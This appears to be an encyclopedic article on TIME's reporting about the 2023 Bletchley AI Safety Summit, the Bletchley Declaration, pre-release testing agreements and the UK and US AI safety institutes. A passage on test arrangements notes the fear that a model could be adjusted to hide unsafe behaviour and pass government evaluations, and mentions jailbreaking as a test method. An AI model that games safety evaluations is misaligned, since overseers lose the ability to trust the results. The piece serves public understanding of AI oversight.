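# TIME's coverage of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit and the AI safety institutes

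## The summit, the two institutes and the TIME articles about them

The AI Safety Summit was the first international summit on the safety of artificial intelligence. The British government held it at Bletchley Park, a country house near London, on 1 and 2 November 2023, and invited governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups. In the same week, Britain and the United States each announced or launched a public body to test advanced AI models, named the UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. The American news magazine TIME reported from the summit and, over the next two years, followed the institutes and AI companies' promises to let governments examine their models.

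Most of this concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were the three leading developers in 2023. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run and study the model without the developer's help, while everyone else has to send text to a copy on the company's computers and read its responses.

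An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack. Pre-release access allows an outside body to run such tests before the public can use the model. In Britain, that access rested on voluntary commitments, which are legally unenforceable promises to a government.

### Why Britain called the summit

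OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Billy Perrigo, TIME's correspondent at Bletchley, treated that release as the start of the story in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). He wrote that ChatGPT gave many users their first sight of what the newest AI systems could do. Its popularity also revived the niche view that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, and governments began to ask whether and how to regulate AI.

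The British government set up a small task force in April 2023, and in May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Perrigo later reported in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that Sunak turned the conversation to risk, invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to agree to give the government pre-release access to their companies' models. In June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend.

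Sunak (2023) gave his public reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help criminals with fraud and cyberattacks. In the least likely and most extreme case, he said, humanity could lose control of AI altogether. He said that only the companies were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He also said that governments lacked the shared understanding of the dangers that they needed to cooperate.

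He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that nobody yet fully understood. The summit ended without binding rules, roughly as its host had intended. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave the summit's purpose as "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI".

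### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, the participating governments issued a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It also includes specialised systems with harmful capabilities, so its scope is a little wider than the usual meaning of "frontier model".

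The signatories saw two main dangers in frontier models, deliberate misuse and developers' failure to keep the models in line with human intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation. The strongest sentence in the text refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. An earlier paragraph covers more ordinary problems, including bias, privacy, accountability and deceptive content, and calls all of them "critically important".

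The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", and named safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. Beyond that, they only encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities, in whatever way suits the context.

The text does not make the responsibility enforceable. It sets no penalty for a company that skips its tests and assigns no institution to check. Each country keeps its own policy. The signatories accept that "our approaches may differ" and ask one another to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. Their firmest commitments are to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. Perrigo accurately reported that officials did not even attempt to agree on enforceable limits. The companies' agreement to let governments test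 new models was separate, and Sunak announced it on the second day.

The coverage gives different counts of the countries involved. Perrigo wrote of delegates from 27 governments and, later in the same article, of 28 countries and the European Union signing the Declaration, which makes 29 signatories if the EU counts as one. The official list of countries "represented" at the summit has the same 29 entries, so 27 cannot be a full count of those present. It probably leaves out the EU and Britain, the host. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, a report for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, also described a 27-country summit.

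British officials also counted the signatories inconsistently. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release of 1 November, includes the EU among the 28 in one line and counts it separately in another. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, refers to "28 governments". New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the current total to 30.

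### Who announced what, and when

The taskforce existed months before either institute. Sunak announced its successor in his Royal Society speech on 26 October, saying "we will establish the world's first AI Safety Institute". He said it would examine new types of AI for every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI four days later, on 30 October. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Unlike the Declaration, it led to duties for companies. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, the measures protecting their models' weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce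 Department set its own threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological. The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the department, 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and testing.

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, during the Bletchley summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute that would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Much of the speech argued that AI safety should cover more than catastrophic risks. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his healthcare plan, she asked, is that not "existential for him"? She was also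 blunter than Sunak about the companies. She said their voluntary commitments were only a first step because, without regulation and strong oversight, some firms put profit ahead of the public.

The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), placed the institute inside NIST. The institute would conduct evaluations and red-teaming, among other work, and give regulators technical guidance on topics such as watermarks for AI-generated content.

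Sunak launched the British institute the next day, 2 November. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its first job was to prepare to test the powerful models that the government expected in 2024.

TIME later got the order of the two announcements wrong. In a February 2024 article on Elizabeth Kelly's appointment as director of the US institute, Will Henshall described Harris's speech and then wrote that the UK "announced the establishment of its own AI safety institute one day later". Sunak had announced it six days before Harris spoke, and the UK launched it on 2 November, the day after her speech.

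Documents from that week show that the UK announced its institute before the US did. The White House fact sheet refers to "the UK's planned AI Safety Institute", and the UK government press release of 1 November mentions Sunak's announcement of "last week". Stickings, reporting on the day, wrote that the Americans were imitating a British move.

The mistake is understandable, because Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, presented the two institutes on 2 November as a decision he had taken "along with Vice President Kamala Harris" and did not mention which country had gone first. But it makes Britain look like the follower, when Britain had announced its institute earlier and already had a team at work in the taskforce. Perrigo wrote in 2025 that the US institute "was established at the same time", which is accurate enough.

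The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. Fortune (2025) reported the British government's statement that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Hogarth's insistence that its focus had been on security "from the start". His claim is hard to reconcile with the founding documents, since Sunak's October speech and the launch announcement both listed bias among the risks to examine. Fortune also noted that the institute had invited grant applications on bias.

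### The TIME articles

TIME's coverage of the summit and the institutes consists of a handful of news reports, several profiles and one long investigation. The main pieces, by date, are these:

- 7 September 2023, profile and interview. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) introduced the head of the taskforce two months before the summit, as part of the magazine's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI.
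- 2 November 2023, news report. Perrigo wrote from Bletchley Park as the summit closed.
- February 2024, news report. Henshall covered Kelly's appointment to lead the US institute.
- 5 September 2024, profiles. For the second annual list, Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, wrote about the UK institute's chief technology officer. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) covered its chief scientist.
- Late 2024, two articles. One concerned a meeting of the international network of safety institutes, the other the difficulty of testing AI models for danger.
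- 16 January 2025, investigation. Perrigo reconstructed how the UK institute got access to models and what it did with that access. The print version, Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, ran in the issue of 27 January.
- August 2025, news report. Harry Booth, a reporter in the London bureau, wrote about a cross-party group that warned that Google's conduct ["sets a dangerous precedent"]

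; the phrase comes from the summary of the article on his author page, TIME's *Harry Booth*.

### The reporters and TIME's own interests

Perrigo wrote the two most substantial pieces. He is a staff correspondent in London who covers the technology industry. TIME notes that his investigation of Facebook's content moderation in Africa was a finalist for the 2022 Orwell Prize, a British award for political writing. Henshall covered technology, mainly AI, as an editorial fellow, a temporary junior post. Tharin Pillay was also an editorial fellow.

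The Tarbell Fellowship helped to pay for Pillay's post. His TIME author page, *Tharin Pillay*, describes him as "currently supported by" the fellowship. Tarbell, a non-profit that trains journalists to cover AI, offers fellows a stipend of up to $50,000 and nine months in a newsroom, and has placed journalists at TIME since 2022. Henshall's author page, *Will Henshall*, lists no outside funder.

Tarbell's money comes largely from donors who worry about the dangers of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Open Philanthropy as the largest, followed by the Future of Life Institute and others with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The Examiner argued that this money amplifies the donors' concerns. Tarbell replied that neither it nor its donors have editorial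 control over what fellows write.

The Examiner offers the 2025 fellows' choice of subjects as evidence but gives no case of a donor altering a story. Such funding could still affect how much a newsroom writes about AI safety. It is less relevant to the summit report and the 2025 investigation, because a staff correspondent wrote both.

TIME's owners also have a stake in the industry. Jacobs (2023) disclosed in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that the owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, and that Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs, had invested in AI companies. He did not name the companies, so readers cannot tell from the disclosure alone whether any of them appear in the coverage of the institutes.

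The magazine also has commercial dealings with the AI industry. In December 2024, TIME and the American company Scale AI launched a conversational feature for TIME's Person of the Year issue, and they later built the TIME AI Agent, which lets readers explore the magazine's journalism.

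## TIME's report from Bletchley Park

TIME published Perrigo's report on 2 November 2023, under the headline "U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress". He reported four main results. Governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and AI companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests. The Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent institute. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair a report on what scientists agree about the capabilities and risks of frontier models.

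The word "limited" was Perrigo's own judgment, because governments had not tried to write enforceable rules and he found the access agreement, which he called Sunak's "headline win", "light on details". He based "meaningful" mostly on the views of the delegates, who welcomed the talks as a first step towards international cooperation on regulating AI.

### The doubt about access

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain "early or priority access" in June. Perrigo pointed out that Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed from that promise, "if at all". Sunak also did not make clear whether governments would receive the models' weights or only use an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's computers. His office did not immediately reply to TIME's request for comment.

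The answer mattered because testers would need the weights to examine a model's internal workings or to run tests that the company could not see. Perrigo's phrase "the source code, or so-called 'weights'" conflates two things. Source code is the program that trains or runs a model, and a company could share it without the weights.

Other reporters also had trouble establishing whether the agreement was binding. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, said it was unclear, while Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), Sunak said that "binding requirements" would probably be needed, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws. The Labour Party, then in opposition, promised the same day to require independent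 tests before release.

### What governments and companies agreed on testing

The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a short statement by the chair. It lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The companies it lists are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

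Its wording is cautious. The participants "recognised the importance of bringing together" governments and developers to test the next generation of models, and accepted that models should be tested before and after release. Governments acknowledged that they have a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate the models developed in their countries. They also planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their ability to run tests, and to share results with other countries where companies would deploy the model.

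The statement sets no deadline, does not oblige companies to hand over models and does not let governments stop a release. It does not mention weights, or even access. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

The UK government described the agreement more strongly in its summary of the whole summit, published the same day. According to the summary, participants agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before release, and companies committed to letting the UK institute test their frontier models before deployment. This is closer to what Perrigo reported, but both documents are statements by the British chair, not contracts with the companies.

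They partly answer Perrigo's question about June. The number of companies had grown from three to ten, or nine if Google and Google DeepMind count as one, and other governments had joined. For the original three, the change was apparently one of degree. A week before the summit, Sunak had said that the companies already trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models, and in his closing speech he welcomed their agreement to "deepen" it. He did not say what the deeper access would include, so Perrigo's doubt about weights was justified.

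China signed the Declaration but did not join the testing agreement. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the summit's first day but was not seen at its public events after that. Kinnard of the Associated Press wrote in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (2023) that China did not attend the second day. The next day, however, the Chinese ministry told Reuters that Wu had been there. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the ministry would not say why China had stayed out of the agreement, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries' participation. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), on the University of Southampton's website, also says that Wu attended the leaders' closed meetings.

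Some well-placed observers were wrong about which countries had joined the testing agreement. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, had chaired one of the summit's roundtables. Yet Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, with the commitment to test models before release. He seems to have merged the testing agreement with the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the official statement, could lead readers to the same mistake, because it attributes the agreement to "the countries and industry leaders represented at Bletchley Park". Perrigo did not make this error, but he wrote only that companies would give "governments" early access, which a reader could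 have taken to include China.

### A pause in training

Outside the front gate, a few protesters from the pressure group PauseAI called for a temporary halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. One of them, Gideon Futerman, told Perrigo that slowing AI development was increasingly popular with the public and that a pause was necessary and achievable.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, disagreed for the time being. He saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size posed significant catastrophic harms. But he expected models up to 1,000 times larger within three or four years, and said the industry would have to consider a pause "very seriously" at some point in the next five years.

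An open letter in March had called for a six-month pause, which many in the industry dismissed as unenforceable. Perrigo reported that some delegates now saw the summit as a step towards an international framework that could enforce a pause. He also quoted Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, who considers AI a serious threat to human existence. Leahy said Britain had done "something really phenomenal" and that, although policy is not made at such meetings, they are where "the groundwork gets laid".

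Delegates also discussed a pause in the closed sessions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects notes agreed with the roundtable chairs. Its notes on a session about losing control of AI state that it might be suitable to restrict or "potentially even" pause some aspects of frontier development. The chair's list of ambitious policies for later summits includes proof of safety before release and government tests during training, but not a pause.

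### Industry influence and the guest list

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She feared that if companies set the tone, the resulting regulation would entrench their power. Perrigo also quoted Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, as telling technology executives at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities.

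In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak told the leaders and executives directly that ever larger models increase demand for chips, cloud computing and data that a few firms control. She welcomed the move towards independent testing but called the companies' voluntary consensus "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national rules. She also asked whether evaluators would have the access and legal protection they needed, a doubt similar to Perrigo's.

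Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society groups came from the US and the UK "if this is truly a global conversation". She also said that the important decisions were opaque even to people in the room.

The official attendee list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), supports her. About three quarters of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on it are American or British. The governments were more varied. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Michael Frank counted nine countries that belonged to none of the main forums on AI, among them China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. But none of the nine joined the testing agreement, nor did any other African or Latin American country.

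Kak's and Marda's organisations signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology. So did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The 12 signatories wanted laws requiring independent tests at every stage of an AI system's development and use, liability for harm, and regulators with the power to impose sanctions.

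### Near-term risks and open models

Kak was more positive about the agenda. She told Perrigo that early signs had suggested the summit would be almost entirely about distant dangers, but that its scope seemed to have widened late on to include present harms. Perrigo concluded that the summit may have bridged the divide between the two groups "to some extent".

That was probably generous, because although the official documents cover both kinds of risk, the chair's summary records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Frank considered which risks to prioritise in some ways the greatest point of contention during and after the summit. Critics feared that focusing on frontier models would take attention away from work on bias and discrimination.

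Perrigo found no similar common ground on open models. Supporters of restrictions considered advanced models too dangerous to distribute freely. Supporters of openness replied that profit-driven companies should not monopolise AI research, and that open models could speed up work on safety. A Politico newsletter reproduced by OpenUK (2023) listed OpenAI and Anthropic as favouring closed models, and Meta, Stability AI and Eleuther as favouring open ones.

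Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Perrigo that the summit had not allowed enough time to find more common ground. In her discussions, people agreed that they needed to go beyond "a binary open/closed-source debate" but not on what to do instead. Others thought opinion leaned towards restrictions. Cuéllar wrote that most of the AI safety community saw serious risks in fully open models, and the roundtable notes include a warning that no one can withdraw an open model after release. Wu, by contrast, called for more open-source AI, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

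### British and American leadership

Perrigo thought Harris's new institute and Biden's executive order "threatened to overshadow" Britain's claim to lead on AI safety. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, played this down, telling TIME, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing."

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, offered a better defence in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He suggested that Britain's summit had pushed the United States into acting. The timing fits his explanation but does not prove it. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), however, Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, thought that British influence over AI might already have peaked, since most leading AI firms were American.

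### The comparison with GCHQ

Perrigo ended with the history of the site. The British government had chosen Bletchley Park for the summit because of its wartime codebreakers, who helped defeat the Nazis. He wrote that if the summit failed to deliver, a better comparison might be what happened after the war. The codebreaking agency became GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that carried out indiscriminate mass surveillance with the American National Security Agency.

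Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, told TIME that successive governments had used "the mythology of Bletchley" to justify surveillance and technological control. She was not surprised that this government would use it while seeking closer ties with the American AI industry.

Most of Perrigo's doubts were about whether governments would get enough access to AI models, but the GCHQ comparison at the end of the article is about how governments use powerful technology. He offered no evidence that the new institute would take part in surveillance. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, was on the institute's advisory board by May 2024, according to AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). That formal link is weak evidence of surveillance, because the institute's work includes national security risks.

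### Other verdicts on the summit

Cuéllar gave the most positive assessment, calling the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough". His organisation, Carnegie, had a stake in that judgment because its staff had advised the British government and argued for an international commitment to test models before release. He based part of his case on the mistaken belief that China had joined the testing agreement.

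Frank's praise is better supported. He called the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance, and in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* he argued that China's signature on the Declaration gave rival governments a common language for discussing shared interests. He also reported one policymaker's view that binding international rules were unlikely soon.

Martin found both agreements "relatively thin on detail" but thought the summit had "moved the world forward". He argued that governments had held no such conversation in the early years of the internet, and that the alternative to this summit was no summit. Gill wrote that two weeks earlier the same results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes".

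ITPro's Rory Bathgate called the summit hollow because each country seemed set to continue with its own laws and ambitions. He quoted Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who expected the Declaration to have no real impact on regulation. That was a fair criticism of the Declaration, but Bathgate did not mention the testing agreement, the main evidence against his verdict.

These accounts differ on few facts. Cuéllar was wrong about which governments joined the testing agreement. Martin called them a "western subset", although they included Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Frank counted seven companies, but the official statement lists ten. The other differences are mostly in emphasis. Bathgate judged the summit by its effect on regulation, while Martin and Gill compared it with what Sunak could realistically have achieved. Perrigo's "limited, but meaningful" is close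 to Martin's view and fits the documents well.

The summit's most prominent statements also did not mention human extinction. The Declaration goes no further than "catastrophic" harm, and Sunak mentioned losing control of AI in his closing speech, but not extinction. The subject did come up elsewhere. According to the UK government's roundtable notes, current models posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. Kinnard also quoted Sunak's warning that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

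Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, called the Bletchley summit exclusive in the Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* (2026). But she thought it compared well with later summits, describing it as "the closest we have come to achieving concrete government commitments" with tangible requirements for companies.

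## TIME's interviews with Ian Hogarth and its investigation of the UK institute

Sunak closed the summit without saying what kind of access to their models the companies had granted, or who would set the terms of the government's tests. TIME had asked Ian Hogarth about this two months earlier, and its reporters continued to cover the issue until August 2025.

### Hogarth and the question of access

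Hogarth made his fortune as a technology entrepreneur and investor, and had put money into more than 50 AI companies. He told TIME that spending time with the people building these companies had made him "quite uncomfortable", because they could see where the technology was heading and the public could not. In April 2023 he argued in a widely read Financial Times essay that AI companies' race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Two months later the government put him in charge of the taskforce.

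In office, Hogarth gave priority to nearer dangers than the superintelligence in his essay, which did not yet exist. He said companies were investing heavily in AI coding tools, which would also help people carry out cyberattacks. He also planned to work on biosecurity, because AI might make dangerous pathogens easier to design and produce. A government team could test existing models for these dangers.

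Hogarth called the taskforce's £100 million the largest investment by any state in AI safety. TIME compared this with the $300 million OpenAI had raised in its latest funding round and the $39.5 billion Google spent on research and development in 2022. Hogarth accepted that Britain could not compete in training frontier models, when a single training run might cost $100 million, but said safety research was "much less capital-intensive".

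Hogarth worked without pay and agreed to give up his stakes in companies that build foundation models (the large, general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT) or tools to make them safe. This addressed the most obvious conflict of interest, though the agreement did not cover every kind of AI company.

The companies had promised access to their models in June, but Hogarth declined to tell TIME what type of access, if any, the government had obtained. The companies kept their models' weights and training data secret, and the taskforce needed some form of access if its research was to match theirs.

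### Why officials wanted to test models themselves

A year later, TIME profiled three more people who had helped to build the institute. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) began by comparing frontier AI with nuclear weapons. Governments had developed nuclear weapons themselves, so officials could follow the technology's progress, but private companies were building frontier AI. Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to design the taskforce and led the negotiations at Bletchley Park, said that governments had protocols for talking to each other but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic". He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies and thought he could connect them with governments.

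Those close ties later caused controversy. In 2026 Anthropic appointed Clifford to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the AI minister. The appointment shows how easily people move between AI companies and the bodies that oversee or fund AI research, though it is not evidence that Clifford favoured the companies in 2023.

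Jade Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI in October 2023 and become the institute's chief technology officer. She told Perrigo that decisions about AI should be made by a body that is "genuinely representing people" rather than by the companies developing it.

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had spent eight years in the industry, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He thought researchers could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, but that capabilities were advancing much faster. He told Perrigo that even companies that wanted to put safety above economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". Part of his job was to plan how the institute should respond if it found a serious danger, such as by recommending how a company should deploy its model.

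Leung's argument about who had the right to decide and Irving's about commercial incentives both support giving an institute the power to overrule companies, which the British one lacked. Irving said the possibility of later regulation had already persuaded many companies to cooperate with the voluntary system.

### What the companies agreed to

Perrigo reconstructed the negotiations in his January 2025 TIME investigation, relying partly on unnamed people who knew about them. At the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, Sunak surprised Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

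Sunak announced their promise of access at a technology conference in London about three weeks later. The two sides had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access", but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. The best outcome for the government was to receive the weights or run the models on its own secure computers, where testers could ask about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets. In the worst case, the companies would host the models and could watch the tests.

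The government's request for the weights strained its relations with the companies, which refused to hand over their most valuable intellectual property. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted to run. They dropped the request and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

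Perrigo called this an early lesson in "where the real power lay". Officials had decided that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them and perhaps losing access. Backing down probably did the institute little harm at first, because when Perrigo wrote, it still lacked the expertise and infrastructure to search a frontier model's weights for dangers. Irving said the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

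The government still did not want the companies to watch its tests. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The companies therefore agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information.

Instead they used harmless stand-ins. Irving explained that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can design advanced experiments with it could do the same with a dangerous one.

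This arrangement gave the government some privacy, but the institute had to trust companies not to keep logs, and Perrigo described no way for it to check. The stand-in questions also test only a model's knowledge, not how well its safeguards work, because a model might help with a harmless virus but refuse to discuss a dangerous one. The institute tests safeguards separately by trying to get round them, which is known as jailbreaking.

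### What the institute tested

In *Our First Year*, the institute's own review of November 2024, Leung and Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, wrote that it had evaluated 16 models. Testers used automated benchmarks of hundreds of questions to measure quickly what a model could do. They also asked experts in particular threats to work through scenarios with the model. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials, novices or computer science students attempted a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measured whether it helped them.

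The institute tests both public and unreleased models. Perrigo established that it had tested at least three models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed the tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in documents published with the models. No one had previously reported the third test, of Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told Perrigo about it, and two of them said it had found no significant new risks.

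All three models came from the companies that had promised access in June 2023. Perrigo identified no pre-release tests of models from the other companies that joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park.

### Perrigo's criticism and the officials' replies

Perrigo credited the institute with winning the industry's respect and hiring well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he wrote that it had not yet proved that its tests could make AI systems safer. It often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests had changed anything. The institute cited security and intellectual property, and Ilott and Leung also wrote that many results contained sensitive material.

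The institute also had no legal power to make a company do anything. The government had economic reasons to avoid a quarrel, since ministers hoped the industry would help a weak economy and the companies could expand in the UK or withdraw. Perrigo wrote that, from one angle, the institute could look like "a taxpayer-funded helper" to rich companies that were releasing potentially dangerous systems.

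Irving largely accepted the point about dependence. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he said, adding that this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system. Leung repeated that governments were the legitimate decision-makers on AI. She and Ilott had also argued that the tests gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". Hogarth called AI safety a global public good and said no company or country could succeed alone.

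Leung gave a good reason for a government to have its own experts, but did not explain how they could prevail over an unwilling company. Hogarth's reply did not address the criticism.

Later evidence partly answers Perrigo's doubt about results. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but did not say how many the companies had fixed.

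### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, TIME published Harry Booth's report on an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. The campaign group PauseAI released the letter on 29 August. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights.

The promises were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies made at the second AI summit, in Seoul. They pledged to "publicly report" what their models could do and what risks they posed, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The summit took place in May 2024, though Booth dated it to February, as did Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google had also promised the White House in July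 2023 to publish reports on its most powerful new models, according to Fortune (2025).

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page account of specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

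Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, had told TechCrunch in early April that the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release, and that Google had already tested it for safety. Days earlier, Google had made it available to all its hundreds of millions of free users. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared this to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

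Google told TIME it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". It named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had shared the model with the UK institute only after its release on 25 March.

That admission is the most important fact in the article. Google truthfully said that the institute had checked the model, but the institute had no chance to find a problem before the public began using it. The Seoul pledges that Booth quoted were about publishing information, so the delay and the unnamed testers are stronger evidence that Google broke them than its late sharing of the model. The late sharing conflicts more directly with the pre-deployment tests that the British government had announced at Bletchley Park, which Booth did not mention.

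Booth reported that other companies had also fallen short. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, said his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name every outside tester and say when the tests took place. Miller himself wanted legislation, saying that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

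### The institute's new name

The institute had changed its name to the "AI Security Institute" a few weeks before the Gemini release. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to Onwurah that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team that worked with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

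In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) thought the institute had stopped working on societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on losing control of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told him the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed.

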